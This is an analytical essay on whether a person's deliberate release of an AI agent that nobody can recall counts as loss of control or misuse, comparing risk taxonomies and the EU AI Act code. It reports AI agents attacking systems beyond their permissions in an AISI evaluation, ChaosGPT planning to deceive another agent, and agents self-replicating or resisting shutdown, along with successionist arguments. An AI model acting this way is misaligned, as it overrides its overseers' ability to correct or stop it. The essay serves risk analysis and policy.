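Stix and colleagues distinguish *affordances*, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, from *permissions*, its authorisation to use them. AISI granted a very broad affordance and left the permissions vague. The ability to recall a system is separate from both. Giving an agent access to the whole internet is not a release if the person can still shut it down, but giving it a single trading account is a release if the person gives up that ability.

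AISI lacked oversight. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and discovered the problem through its general security checks. The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July, and Willison describes a timeline of the worst case that covers 34.5 hours. For up to three days, then, AISI could have halted the agents but did not know it needed to.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. By Bengio's it was not, since there was a clear way to regain control, which took an hour. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on safety engineering, hold that control is lost when a system comes to operate outside its safety constraints. By that standard, AISI temporarily lost control. An engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK called the incident goal-seeking behaviour rather than loss of control in the popular sense. In a follow-up published in October, AISI (2026) treats the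 incident as a failure of alignment as well as of containment, which seems right because AISI intended the access but not the attacks.

Stopping the agents did not undo everything they had done. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the accounts and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the material, to remove it. If an agent had instead installed and started an open-weight model on someone else's server, that copy would have kept running even if AISI had ended all its own runs. That would have been an escape, even though AISI had given the agents the access they needed, because AISI never agreed to give up the ability to recall what it had released.

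### Wording that settles the question

In published definitions, whether the programmer's deliberate release counts as loss of control tends to depend on a word or two that the writers may have chosen with escaped systems in mind. Stix and colleagues collect several of these definitions, including those in the EU's code of practice, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy proposal.

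| Definition | Deciding words | Does it cover the released agent? | A change that would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | "outside of anyone's control" | Yes | Add "against the intentions of whoever started them" |
| *A Behavioural Framework* | outside "effective human or automated control" | Yes, unless an automatic cut-off still works | The same addition |
| EU code of practice | "humans losing the ability" to direct, modify or shut down a model | Probably, if "humans" means people in general | Replace "humans" with "the person who started it" and "losing" with "being deprived of" |
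| RAND | "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences" | Only if the consequences go beyond what the programmer intended | Delete "unintended" |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | behaviour "contrary to its instruction", among other deviations | Probably not while it does as she told it, unless replacing deleted copies counts as subverting shutdown | Add "or runs when nobody can shut it down" |
| Gladstone Action Plan | "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact" | Only once people have tried to contain it and failed | Replace "escapes" with "is beyond" |

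A definition meant to include deliberate release should describe the state in which humans lack control and add "whether or not anyone intended it". It should also limit how much harm stopping an agent may cause, so that the agent doesn't count as under control merely because some government could shut it down by wrecking its own economy.

A definition that excludes deliberate release is harder to draft. The word "unintended" isn't enough, because the programmer intended her agent to be unstoppable but the model's developer and the hosts did not. The definition has to specify whose intention counts. If it is the releaser's, the definition must still cover the man whose stop command had failed without his knowledge and the man who burned his keys under threat. Neither wanted an agent he couldn't stop, so a rule based only on whether someone started the agent on purpose would wrongly exclude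 them both.

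## Whether the person who releases an AI is misusing it

The programmer's release could instead be called misuse. Misuse has three parts: a person who uses an AI system, a harmful or criminal aim, and a system that serves that aim. All three are present when a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand letters in which invented orphans ask for money.

### Which parts a release has

The programmer built the agent, instructed it and started it. After that the agent has no user, because nobody gives it work or reads its results. That doesn't excuse her, just as leaving a station before a time bomb goes off doesn't excuse the person who planted it.

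The person who releases the agent has no harmful aim. She wants it to trade and to keep trading. She accepted a risk of harm but did not try to cause it, a distinction that criminal law also recognises. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse also requires an instruction to cause harm, which she did not give.

A criminal aim would also be enough to make a release misuse, so the classification would depend on local law. If a country banned starting an agent that nobody can stop, every deliberate release there would be misuse, but the same act in a neighboring country might not be, even though the agent would be equally dangerous in both.

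The programmer's agent serves her aim, at least until its goals drift. But some people might release an AI without wanting anything from it. Activists who open the cages at a fur farm are not using the mink, and someone who frees an AI because she thinks it deserves freedom is more like them than like the fraudster.

### ChaosGPT

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes a video from April 2023 in which a user told an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". ChaosGPT ran on Auto-GPT, open-source software that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of steps. The user also set the agent to "continuous" mode, so that it would keep running until it had finished.

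ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and chose the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It started a second AI agent to help with the research, but that agent answered that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the second agent into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching Google. It affected the outside world only by posting two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

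The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* uses ChaosGPT to illustrate the danger from individual bad actors, while noting that it had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate weapons. The case appears to have every element of misuse, but it was not a release, because the user could close the program at any moment and OpenAI could have cut off the models it ran on. Running it in continuous mode was delegation, since this only removed the need for the user to approve each step.

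The user may not even have meant harm. Someone who seriously wanted to exterminate humanity would probably not post a video of the attempt. The user may have been curious or joking, and Vice's reporter did find it funny. A person's instructions to an agent are good evidence of what the agent will try to do, but weaker evidence of what the person wants.

ChaosGPT is harder to dismiss as a joke now. In AISI's July 2026 tests, an agent invented people to vouch for malicious code without anyone asking it to. A model from this year might get much further with ChaosGPT's three goals than ChaosGPT did, if it didn't refuse them.

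### Reasons for giving up recall

Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* say that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control because they want to do harm. But not everyone who wants to do harm has a reason to release an AI they can't recall. A criminal who locks a hospital's computers for ransom must be able to unlock them, or the hospital has no reason to pay. Someone who wants destruction for its own sake does have a reason, because neither their arrest nor a change of heart could then stop the AI.

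Most people who want to profit from an agent have a reason to keep its keys, because the keys control its wallet. But giving up the keys could also be profitable. An agent could send its maker a share of its earnings, as in one of the designs that Qu and colleagues describe, and some customers might pay more for an agent that its owner can't tamper with. Automaton, whose agents have to cover their own costs, is the closest to a product of this kind.

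Neither edition lists profit or curiosity among the motives for deliberately undermining control, although these motives seem to have mattered more than malice in the real projects so far. Spore.fun and TEE_HEE were largely experiments, but Phala was also selling sealed computing, so its curiosity is hard to separate from its commercial interest.

The wish to protect a system from outside interference, which Bengio also lists, can be respectable. If nobody holds an agent's keys, no owner can secretly post in its name, as the owner of Terminal of Truths could. Similarly, a father who puts money into an irrevocable trust for his children can't take it back. But a trustee manages that money, and a court can replace the trustee, so somebody still has control.

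Only Bengio and colleagues list emotional attachment, which might lead people to lift an AI's restrictions, but lifting restrictions is not yet release. A woman who gets her AI companion to talk without its usual filters can still close the app. If the company planned to shut the companion down, she would have a reason to go further, and she could build a replacement from an open-weight model and give it its own money and servers.

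### Advocates of succession

Concern for an AI's interests can also be a matter of principle. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, is the unnamed "founding figure" whom Bengio quotes on succession. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton suggested regarding some AI systems as citizens instead of tools, and called it unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves. He argued that people with different goals mostly manage to live together, so AIs with their own goals need not be a catastrophe. He would not give this freedom to some systems, such as self-driving cars.

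In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
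4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton also thinks people should welcome this. Humans can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but they will understand the minds they design, and those minds will design others. He considers this one of the great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars and the beginning of life, and says "we should be proud that we are giving rise to this great transition". In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

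Patel accepted the four steps but replied that not all changes are alike. A Russian who was tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted.

None of this is advice to release an agent. If succession is inevitable, it will happen without the programmer's help. Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and a lone releaser imposes the agent on everyone else. A successionist could reply with the first step of Sutton's own argument, that nobody speaks for humanity and so there is nobody to ask, but then the releaser can't consent on humanity's behalf either.

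Other advocates describe the idea differently. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco for people interested in building a "worthy successor". He wants an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself", according to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans "an intermediary step" and compares them to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then makes way for a larger one. Google's co-founder Larry Page argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Page's view comes closest to a reason for release, since anyone who thinks a restraint is wrong has a reason to remove it.

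Some people want humanity to survive but to leave the important decisions to AI. Teslo calls this "handoverism". In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The blogger compares the idea to representative democracy, in which voters hand power to politicians. But nobody can remove a released agent the way voters can remove a politician.

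Bentham's Bulldog would not approve of the programmer anyway, and wants strong evidence that an AI isn't scheming, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company, before anyone hands much over to it. The programmer's trading agent is a small example of the amoral, profit-maximising AIs that the essay warns could gain control of most of the world's resources.

### How many people would do it

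Bengio found limited evidence about how many people would want to cause loss of control deliberately. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still reported significant uncertainty about how common such motives are and whether people who have them could get future AI systems to undermine control.

There is little evidence about people's opinions, and most of it is about a different question. Teslo says that successionism doesn't seem popular or common, and the *Wall Street Journal* essay calls it a niche position with influential believers. Handover may have more support. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it. That is one person's estimate, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Even someone who wants humanity to entrust its future to a well-tested AI in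 2040 could be horrified by what the programmer did.

Labels make it harder to count the people who might release an AI. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. These people need an AI that does what they want, so they have little reason to release one.

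Public statements also reveal little about who might start an unstoppable agent at home. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute about whether humans should willingly step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams doesn't believe him, as the title of the piece makes clear. This dispute is about how society should be governed, rather than who might release an agent.

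Even a very small share of users wanting to release an agent could be enough, because Bengio's warning concerns a single motivated person with a capable enough system. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. If one in a million of them wanted to release an agent, that would be 700 people, and a survey of 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Most of the 700 would presumably lack the skill or the money, but better agents will reduce the need for both.

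### Two separate intentions

Someone who releases an AI intends to give up the ability to recall it, and may also intend to cause harm. People can have either intention without the other, as these four cases show.

| | Meant to give up recall | Did not mean to give up recall |
|---|---|---|
| Meant harm | A man tells a self-copying agent to disable hospital computers, then destroys the only keys: misuse and loss of control | ChaosGPT, if its user meant what he or she typed: misuse without loss of control |
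| Meant no harm | The programmer's trading agent: loss of control without misuse | The trading firm's escaped agent: loss of control without misuse |

The right-hand column includes people who could still recall the AI and people who lost that ability by accident. If ChaosGPT had been capable enough to copy itself beyond its user's reach, the case would have been both misuse and loss of control, even though the user never meant to give up control.

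One objection is that the two intentions are not really independent, because giving up recall over a capable enough agent is so likely to cause harm that nobody could do it innocently. This is partly right, since someone who drops bricks off a motorway bridge without looking can't credibly claim to have meant no harm. But the objection is strong for an agent that is good at hacking and weak for one that can only sell second-hand books. Even a near-certainty of harm would show only that the releaser was willing to cause it. Someone who frees an AI for its own sake may sincerely hope that nobody gets hurt, as the fur-farm activists presumably hope that the mink won't kill local wildlife.

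### What punishing the releaser can achieve

There is a good case for calling every deliberate release misuse anyway. A person chose it, and laws can influence people. The threat of prison might have deterred the programmer, and a court can punish her if it didn't, but that threat can't deter a trading program. Calling the release misuse also means she can't excuse herself by blaming the AI. And it draws attention to the time before the release, when a host that checks its customers or a model that refuses the request might still prevent it.

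All of this is true of the programmer, but the agent is still running. Similarly, the mink would still be in the woods after police arrested the activists. A judge can usually order an offender to stop, but the programmer couldn't obey such an order. To stop the agent, somebody would have to find its copies, get hosts in several countries to delete them, and cut off its money. The trading firm's escaped agent would require the same work.

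Deterrence also depends on the motive. Someone who releases an agent for profit can weigh the profit against the risk of prison. Someone who believes that restraining digital minds is wrong, or who wants to save an AI companion from deletion, may be willing to go to prison for it. Anyone who expects to remain anonymous has less to fear.

Regulators could widen "misuse" to cover recklessness as well as malice, which would include the programmer. It would also include the trading firm if the firm had been careless enough, so "misuse" would no longer distinguish releases from escapes. The release would still be just as much a loss of control under the wider definition, because someone would have to contain the AI as well as deal with the person responsible.

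## Why risk taxonomies classify the same case differently

Taxonomies of AI risk sort what could go wrong under a few headings, such as "malicious use" and "malfunctions". The programmer's agent is hard to classify in most of them because she released it on purpose but meant no harm, and now nobody can stop it.

Suppose she also instructs the agent to resist any attempt to shut it down. She then destroys the keys and leaves, as before, and still wants the agent only to trade. The added instruction matters because some taxonomies classify cases by whether the AI works against human control, and hers now does.

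### Filed under malfunctions

Bengio's example of a person who cedes control to an AI is nearly identical to this case. The 2025 safety report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, with unreliability and bias, though a reader might look for Bengio's example under malicious use. That category covers fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

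A diagram in that chapter divides loss of control into passive and active, then splits the active kind by whether someone designed or instructed the system to undermine control. The programmer's agent belongs on the intended branch, so it is classified as a malfunction even though it is doing exactly what she told it to do.

The chapter's structure probably explains this. Bengio asks whether future AI systems will be able to undermine human control, and then whether they would. An instruction from a person is one reason they might, and misalignment is another. The AI would need the same abilities in either case, so it makes sense to discuss the two together. Most of the discussion is about misalignment.

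The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, keeps the three headings and still places loss of control among the malfunctions, so the problem remains. It drops the diagram and has a short passage on AI systems that someone has "directed to undermine control". It lists three conditions for loss of control: a capable enough system, a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. It counts a person's instruction as one source of that propensity.

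Part of the discussion of passive loss of control has moved from malfunctions to a chapter on human autonomy, under systemic risks. It fits better there, because a bank can trust its software too much without anything malfunctioning. By the same reasoning, the programmer's agent would not belong under malfunctions either.

A cross-reference would be a smaller change, and the 2026 report already has one for a similar problem. Its chapter on reliability is about accidental failures, but attackers can also cause failures deliberately, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that an agent reads. Bengio and colleagues describe these attacks in a box and refer the reader to the chapter on cyberattacks. They could add a similar cross-reference for intentional loss of control, although a reference to malicious use would still not fit the programmer, who isn't malicious.

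### Loss of control in its own right

The Singapore research agenda avoids the difficulty because it gives loss of control its own section, with no heading above it that implies a cause. The section covers scenarios from accidental to intentional. It lists deliberate release as one route, alongside AI systems that undermine control themselves and a gradual shift of economic and political influence towards AI.

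The agenda cites Conway, the project behind Automaton, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as early signs. These are better examples of autonomy than of lost control, because hosts can often still stop such agents. The agenda is more persuasive when it compares such systems to invasive species. Ecologists count both rabbits in Australia and zebra mussels in the Great Lakes as invasions, although the landowner Thomas Austin deliberately released the rabbits in 1859 to hunt them, and the mussels arrived by accident in ships' ballast water.

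Uuk and colleagues exclude the programmer's agent because they study only active loss of control that no human intended. They chose active loss of control because an AI that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. The programmer's agent also resists correction, so this reason would justify including it.

Their idea of control would exclude it anyway. They distinguish four kinds:

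- Under explicit control, the system follows orders literally.
- Under implicit control, it interprets orders with common sense.
- Under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want.
- Under delegated control, it acts without orders, on what it believes people would approve of.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control. They set aside explicit and delegated control because those raise different safety problems. The programmer gives her agent explicit orders until she leaves, and after that the agent is closest to the delegated kind, so their study covers neither stage of the case.

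Uuk and colleagues do not claim that deliberate release falls outside loss of control. They had to choose a manageable set of experiments to grade, and they list the missing delegated cases among the study's limitations. They also point out that autonomous replication and persuasion matter for misuse, so a regulator worried about releases can still use part of their evidence but should not read "weakly plausible" as a judgment about releases.

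### On purpose, by mistake or by itself

Older taxonomies mostly classify cases by how an AI became dangerous. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists four ways this can happen: on purpose, by mistake, because of the environment, or independently, through changes the system makes to itself. Each can happen before or after deployment, which makes eight categories.

The programmer acted on purpose, but whether she did so before or after deployment depends on what "deployment" means. If it means publishing the open-weight model, she acted afterwards, by giving orders to a finished product. If it means launching her agent, she made the agent dangerous beforehand. Yampolskiy describes both kinds of case, and expected that off-the-shelf AI to which people "just add goals" would make the post-deployment kind much easier.

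Yampolskiy's category for deliberate acts after deployment doesn't require malice. It includes people who help an AI escape from a laboratory because they believe that all intelligent beings should be free. An agent that resists shutdown because its designer was careless goes in a category for mistakes, and one that rewrites its own strategy and starts selling stolen passwords goes in a category for dangers that arise independently. Yampolskiy concedes that most problems fit several categories, and says he puts each in the one where it is most likely to occur.

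This scheme is now mainly of historical interest, because a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has reworked it into the classification by cause used in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from published work. The team chose it because it was widely cited, simple and comprehensive. They illustrate it with someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, which counts as a deliberate act after deployment. On one reading, the programmer's release belongs in the same category. But the propagandist can stop at any time, while the programmer may not be able to stop the AI once it is released, and the scheme doesn't record that difference.

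The MIT team's version replaces the boxes with three codes, for entity, intent and timing. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes these as who causes a risk, whether the outcome is intended, and when it emerges. Deliberate release by a person is coded as human, intentional and post-deployment.

However, these codes describe risks, and a single release can involve several, so two people could code the same release differently without either making a mistake. The programmer intended that nobody could stop the agent, but she did not intend the password sales. The agent makes those sales, so a coder could reasonably mark that risk as caused by AI and unintended by any human.

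*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four headings: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes the causes as intentional, environmental, accidental and internal, which closely matches Yampolskiy's four answers. Deliberate release comes under malicious use, in its own subsection, "Unleashing AI Agents", between those on bioterrorism and AI-driven propaganda.

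Some of the people in that subsection want to cause harm, but others believe that AI should succeed humanity, or have become attached to a chatbot and want it to be autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues call some of them well-intentioned, and argue that an unleashed AI could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to harm anyone. In practice, the category is for deliberate acts, and the name "malicious" is misleading because it suggests that the programmer wished people ill.

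Hendrycks and colleagues write of people who intentionally create "rogue AIs", but put them under malicious use and keep the heading "rogue AIs" for systems that go wrong by themselves. The released agent therefore falls under malicious use, and the trading firm's escaped agent under rogue AIs. The paper divides its suggested remedies in the same way, with customer identity checks and restricted access to dangerous models under malicious use, and research on keeping AI controllable under rogue AIs. The malicious use remedies might have prevented the programmer from starting her agent, but someone trying to stop it now would have to look under rogue AIs.

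### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. It covers only harm on the scale of a whole society, so the programmer's agent isn't in it on Monday. Suppose that a year later its copies, all selling at once, set off a stock market crash. The questions are:

1. Is one identifiable group primarily accountable for creating the AI? If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".
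2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, "criminal weaponization", and if so, Type 6, "state weaponization".

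If the programmer is the creator, the answer to the first question is yes. She thought she was launching a small trading agent, so the answer to the second is no, and the crash is Type 2. If she had expected an enormous impact and foreseen the danger but not cared, it would be Type 4. If she had wanted a crash, it would be Type 5.

The programmer didn't train the model, so its developer may be the creator instead. If the developer expected the model to change society but thought it was safe, the crash would be Type 3. Or perhaps nobody is primarily accountable, because the developer, the programmer and the volunteers who wrote the agent software each made part of the system, and the crash would be Type 1. With modest changes to what people expected or to who counts as the creator, the same crash could fit five of the six types.

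This happens because Critch and Russell ask about the people who create a technology, but other people can run an open-weight model. They criticise Yampolskiy's scheme for a related problem, its assumption that an AI's creators share one intention. Their answer was Type 1, which covers any harm without a single accountable creator. This ensures that every harm fits somewhere in the taxonomy, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the developer or the programmer counts as the creator.

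Grey and Segerie also sort risks by responsibility, but none of their three categories fits this case. They define misuse as deploying AI to cause harm, which she isn't doing. Misalignment means that the AI pursues goals different from those people intended, but her agent is pursuing the goals she intended. Systemic risks are threats that no single actor intended, but she intended to make her agent unstoppable. The case would fit only if the agent drifted from her instructions, which would be misalignment, or if someone showed that she wanted to hurt people, which would be misuse.

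The Google DeepMind scheme, by Shah and colleagues, has four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Where this case fits depends on what the instruction to resist involves. If resisting means quietly starting another copy, the programmer hasn't told the agent to harm anyone, and the case has no obvious place. If she expects the agent to break into the systems of any host that tries to delete it, she has in effect ordered harm in advance, which is misuse. The same attack would also count as misalignment if the agent knowingly did such damage against its developer's intentions.

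*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can use, applies similar categories to agents. Misuse requires a malicious actor, and mistakes and misalignment are erroneous or unintended actions, so a well-meaning release again fits none of these categories. Structural risks arise when large numbers of agents act in place of people. If many agents withdrew money from banks at the same moment, they could cause a bank run. Ten thousand released agents might do this, though one couldn't, so each release would matter mainly because it added to the total.

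### How much damage it does

Stix and colleagues considered grouping scenarios by cause, but most involved several causes, one setting off another, that they could not separate consistently, so they grouped them by outcome instead. They drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the harm. Eight of these were what they call bounded loss of control, and the other four ended in human extinction.

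They place each scenario on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

The threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. If the programmer's agent started stealing $1 million a month, the theft would score 41 after a month and 55 after ten years. It would take nearly 117 years to reach the threshold, and until then it would count as a deviation, a category meant for events that are easy to contain.

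Sorting by outcome has the advantage that nobody needs to know the programmer's motive, but her motive matters in other parts of the work. Stix and colleagues name two possible catalysts for loss of control, misalignment and other malfunctions, and a person who wants it to happen is neither. They also warn that it can be hard to say when control was lost, because the problem may develop gradually without people noticing. It is often easy to say with a deliberate release, and in this case the programmer lost control when she destroyed the keys.

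In their literature review, Barrett and colleagues treat whether loss of control is intentional, whether it is active or passive, and how fast it happens as separate perspectives, so one case can be classified on all three. The programmer's agent is intentional, active and sudden. A company that gradually hands over its decisions, knowing that it won't be able to take them back, is intentional, passive and gradual. In Bengio's diagram, this company would fall on the passive branch, but its intent would go unrecorded because the diagram separates intentional from unintentional cases only on the active branch.

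### Where the agent lands

| Scheme | Year | What it sorts on | Where the programmer's agent lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 2015 | Cause and timing | On purpose, before or after deployment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2023 | Type of cause | Malicious use, even though she means well |
| Critch and Russell | 2023 | Who is accountable, and what they expected and intended | Nowhere until it does society-wide harm, then probably "bigger than expected" |
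| *The AI risk repository* | 2024 | Entity, intent and timing | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Bengio | 2025 | Effect on human control, then human intent | Intended active loss of control, under malfunctions |
| Shah and colleagues | 2025 | Who causes harm against the developer's intentions | Misuse if resisting includes attacks, otherwise unclear |
| Grey and Segerie | 2025 | Who or what is primarily responsible | No clear place |
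| Stix and colleagues | 2025 | Severity and persistence of the outcome | Deviation, until the damage passes $1.4 billion |
| Barrett and colleagues | 2025 | Several separate dimensions | Intentional, active and sudden |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | Effect on human control | "Directed to undermine control", under malfunctions |
| Singapore research agenda | 2026 | Whether humans have control | Loss of control through deliberate release |
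| Uuk and colleagues | 2026 | The developer's control, where no human intended its loss | Outside the study |

Most of these placements don't contradict one another, because the taxonomies sort cases by different criteria. Grey and Segerie wanted to find the points where someone could intervene, so they classified cases by who was responsible. Stix and colleagues wanted to help governments decide which scenarios deserve attention, so they classified cases by how bad the outcome would be. The two schemes don't imply different predictions about what the agent will do next.

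One of the deeper differences is whether anything has to go wrong before a case counts. Critch and Russell begin with harm to society, and Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control shouldn't include events below their threshold. Under Bengio's definition, an agent that nobody can stop counts from the first day, even if it only sells second-hand books. Counting cases this early is better for preventing harm, because there may still be few copies of the agent, but it also includes some agents that never hurt anyone.

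Authors also disagree about whose intention makes a loss of control "intentional." Uuk and colleagues always mean a human's, while Barrett and colleagues include cases where the AI itself acts to take control. If an AI at a laboratory secretly planned its own escape and succeeded, Uuk and colleagues would classify the loss of control as unintentional, and Barrett and colleagues would classify it as intentional. Combining their figures for intentional loss of control would therefore mix escapes planned by AIs with deliberate releases by humans, which need quite different prevention.

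### One label or several

Exclusive categories are useful because the totals add up and each incident clearly belongs to one team. They can also expose gaps. Critch and Russell model their tree on fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. But they also warn that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, for example if it sorts incidents by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

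A scheme that puts each case in only one category has to rank the facts about the case and discard some. If a regulator files every deliberate release under misuse and only escapes under loss of control, the figures can be misleading. If there were 70 escapes and 10 releases in one year, then 40 escapes and 50 releases in the next, reported loss of control would fall from 70 to 40, while the number of agents that nobody can stop would rise from 80 to 90. A hosting company that used the official figures to decide how many people it needed to hunt down copies would cut staff when it needed more.

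A case can also go unrecorded. Suppose one agency counts misuse only if someone intended harm, and another counts loss of control only if nobody intended it. The programmer's release was deliberate but not meant to cause harm, so neither agency records it. Both definitions are sensible, and the gap is visible only when someone compares them.

A public incident database might miss an unstoppable AI agent until it hurts someone. Grey and Segerie describe the AI Incident Database as documenting over 1,000 real-world cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. An agent that has so far traded quietly has done neither, and by the time it is recorded, there could be many more copies to find.

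Allowing several labels fixes this but makes double counting possible. If 200 incidents are misuse, 90 are loss of control and 50 are both, adding the totals gives 290 incidents when there were only 240. Statisticians already handle similar overlaps, such as a death caused by a drunk driver that appears in both road safety and crime figures. Each AI incident needs one reference number, and anyone publishing totals should state how many incidents the categories share.

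A harder problem is that the labels misuse, misalignment and systemic stop distinguishing incidents if nearly every incident gets all three. Grey and Segerie expect most real-world AI risks to combine several causes, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which didn't fit any one category. More labels also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of three independent labels, they agree on all three only about 73% of the time.

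Hospitals have a workable compromise, in which a patient can have several diagnoses but one ward is responsible for the patient. Similarly, one organization could be responsible for containing an agent that nobody can stop, with separate entries in the agent's record for whether someone deliberately gave up the ability to recall it and whether anyone meant harm. The same team would then handle the trading firm's agent and the programmer's, but their records would have different entries for how each became impossible to stop.

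This arrangement also suits the order in which facts usually emerge. A host that deletes a copy and sees another appear elsewhere learns early that the agent is hard to stop. It may take months to find out who started it, and a trial may be needed to establish why. A scheme that sorts first on intent leaves the case unclassified until then or makes someone guess. If the first entry is instead whether anyone can stop the agent, the containment team can start work while the intent is still unknown.

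## Deliberate release under the EU AI Act

Omitting the programmer's agent from a law matters more than omitting it from a taxonomy, because a gap in the law may leave nobody with a duty to prevent or report the release. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no article on loss of control. The term appears in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act.

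### Articles, recitals and the code

Only the Act's articles are legally binding. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, to assess and mitigate the large-scale dangers that may come from developing, selling or using these models, and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

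The recitals, which come before the articles, are numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons. They are not legally binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

The code is voluntary. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with Article 55, although following the code is not conclusive evidence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A developer that hasn't signed has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

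If the texts conflict, the articles prevail. Article 3's definition of systemic risk does not depend on anyone's intent. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that use a model.

### The code's definition, phrase by phrase

The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is loss of control, which it defines as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...".

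"Humans" could mean any human, the developer, or people in general. If one person losing control were enough, publishing an open-weight model would always count, because the developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The drafters can hardly have meant that, since the code treats publication as a normal way to distribute a model and ends some security duties once a model is published. If "humans" means people in general, the programmer's agent counts as loss of control, but a stolen model that the thief can switch off does not.

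The definition does not limit "losing" to accidental or unwilling loss. "Direct, modify, or shut down" could mean losing all three abilities or any one of them. The builders of TEE_HEE couldn't alter their chatbot for a week but could always unplug it, so their case counts only if losing one ability is enough. The programmer has lost all three, so that case counts under either reading.

The phrase "a model" is the most awkward, but it probably includes running copies. The chapter covers models and excludes the AI systems that people build from them, and the programmer's agent is a system. On a strict reading, nobody has lost the ability to modify her model, since anyone can download a copy and change it. But that reading would also exclude the trading firm's escaped agent, and it fits poorly with the code's examples, which include self-replication, something only a running copy can do. Under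 the code, signatories should also consider the software around a model, which supports the broader reading.

The definition then lists eight things from which loss of control "may emerge", including misalignment, deception, power-seeking and self-replication. All eight are traits or behaviors of an AI rather than human decisions, which may mean the drafters had only escapes in mind. But the list covers self-replication no matter who told the AI to copy itself, and self-replication is how the programmer's agent stays beyond anyone's reach. The word "may" also leaves room for causes not on the list.

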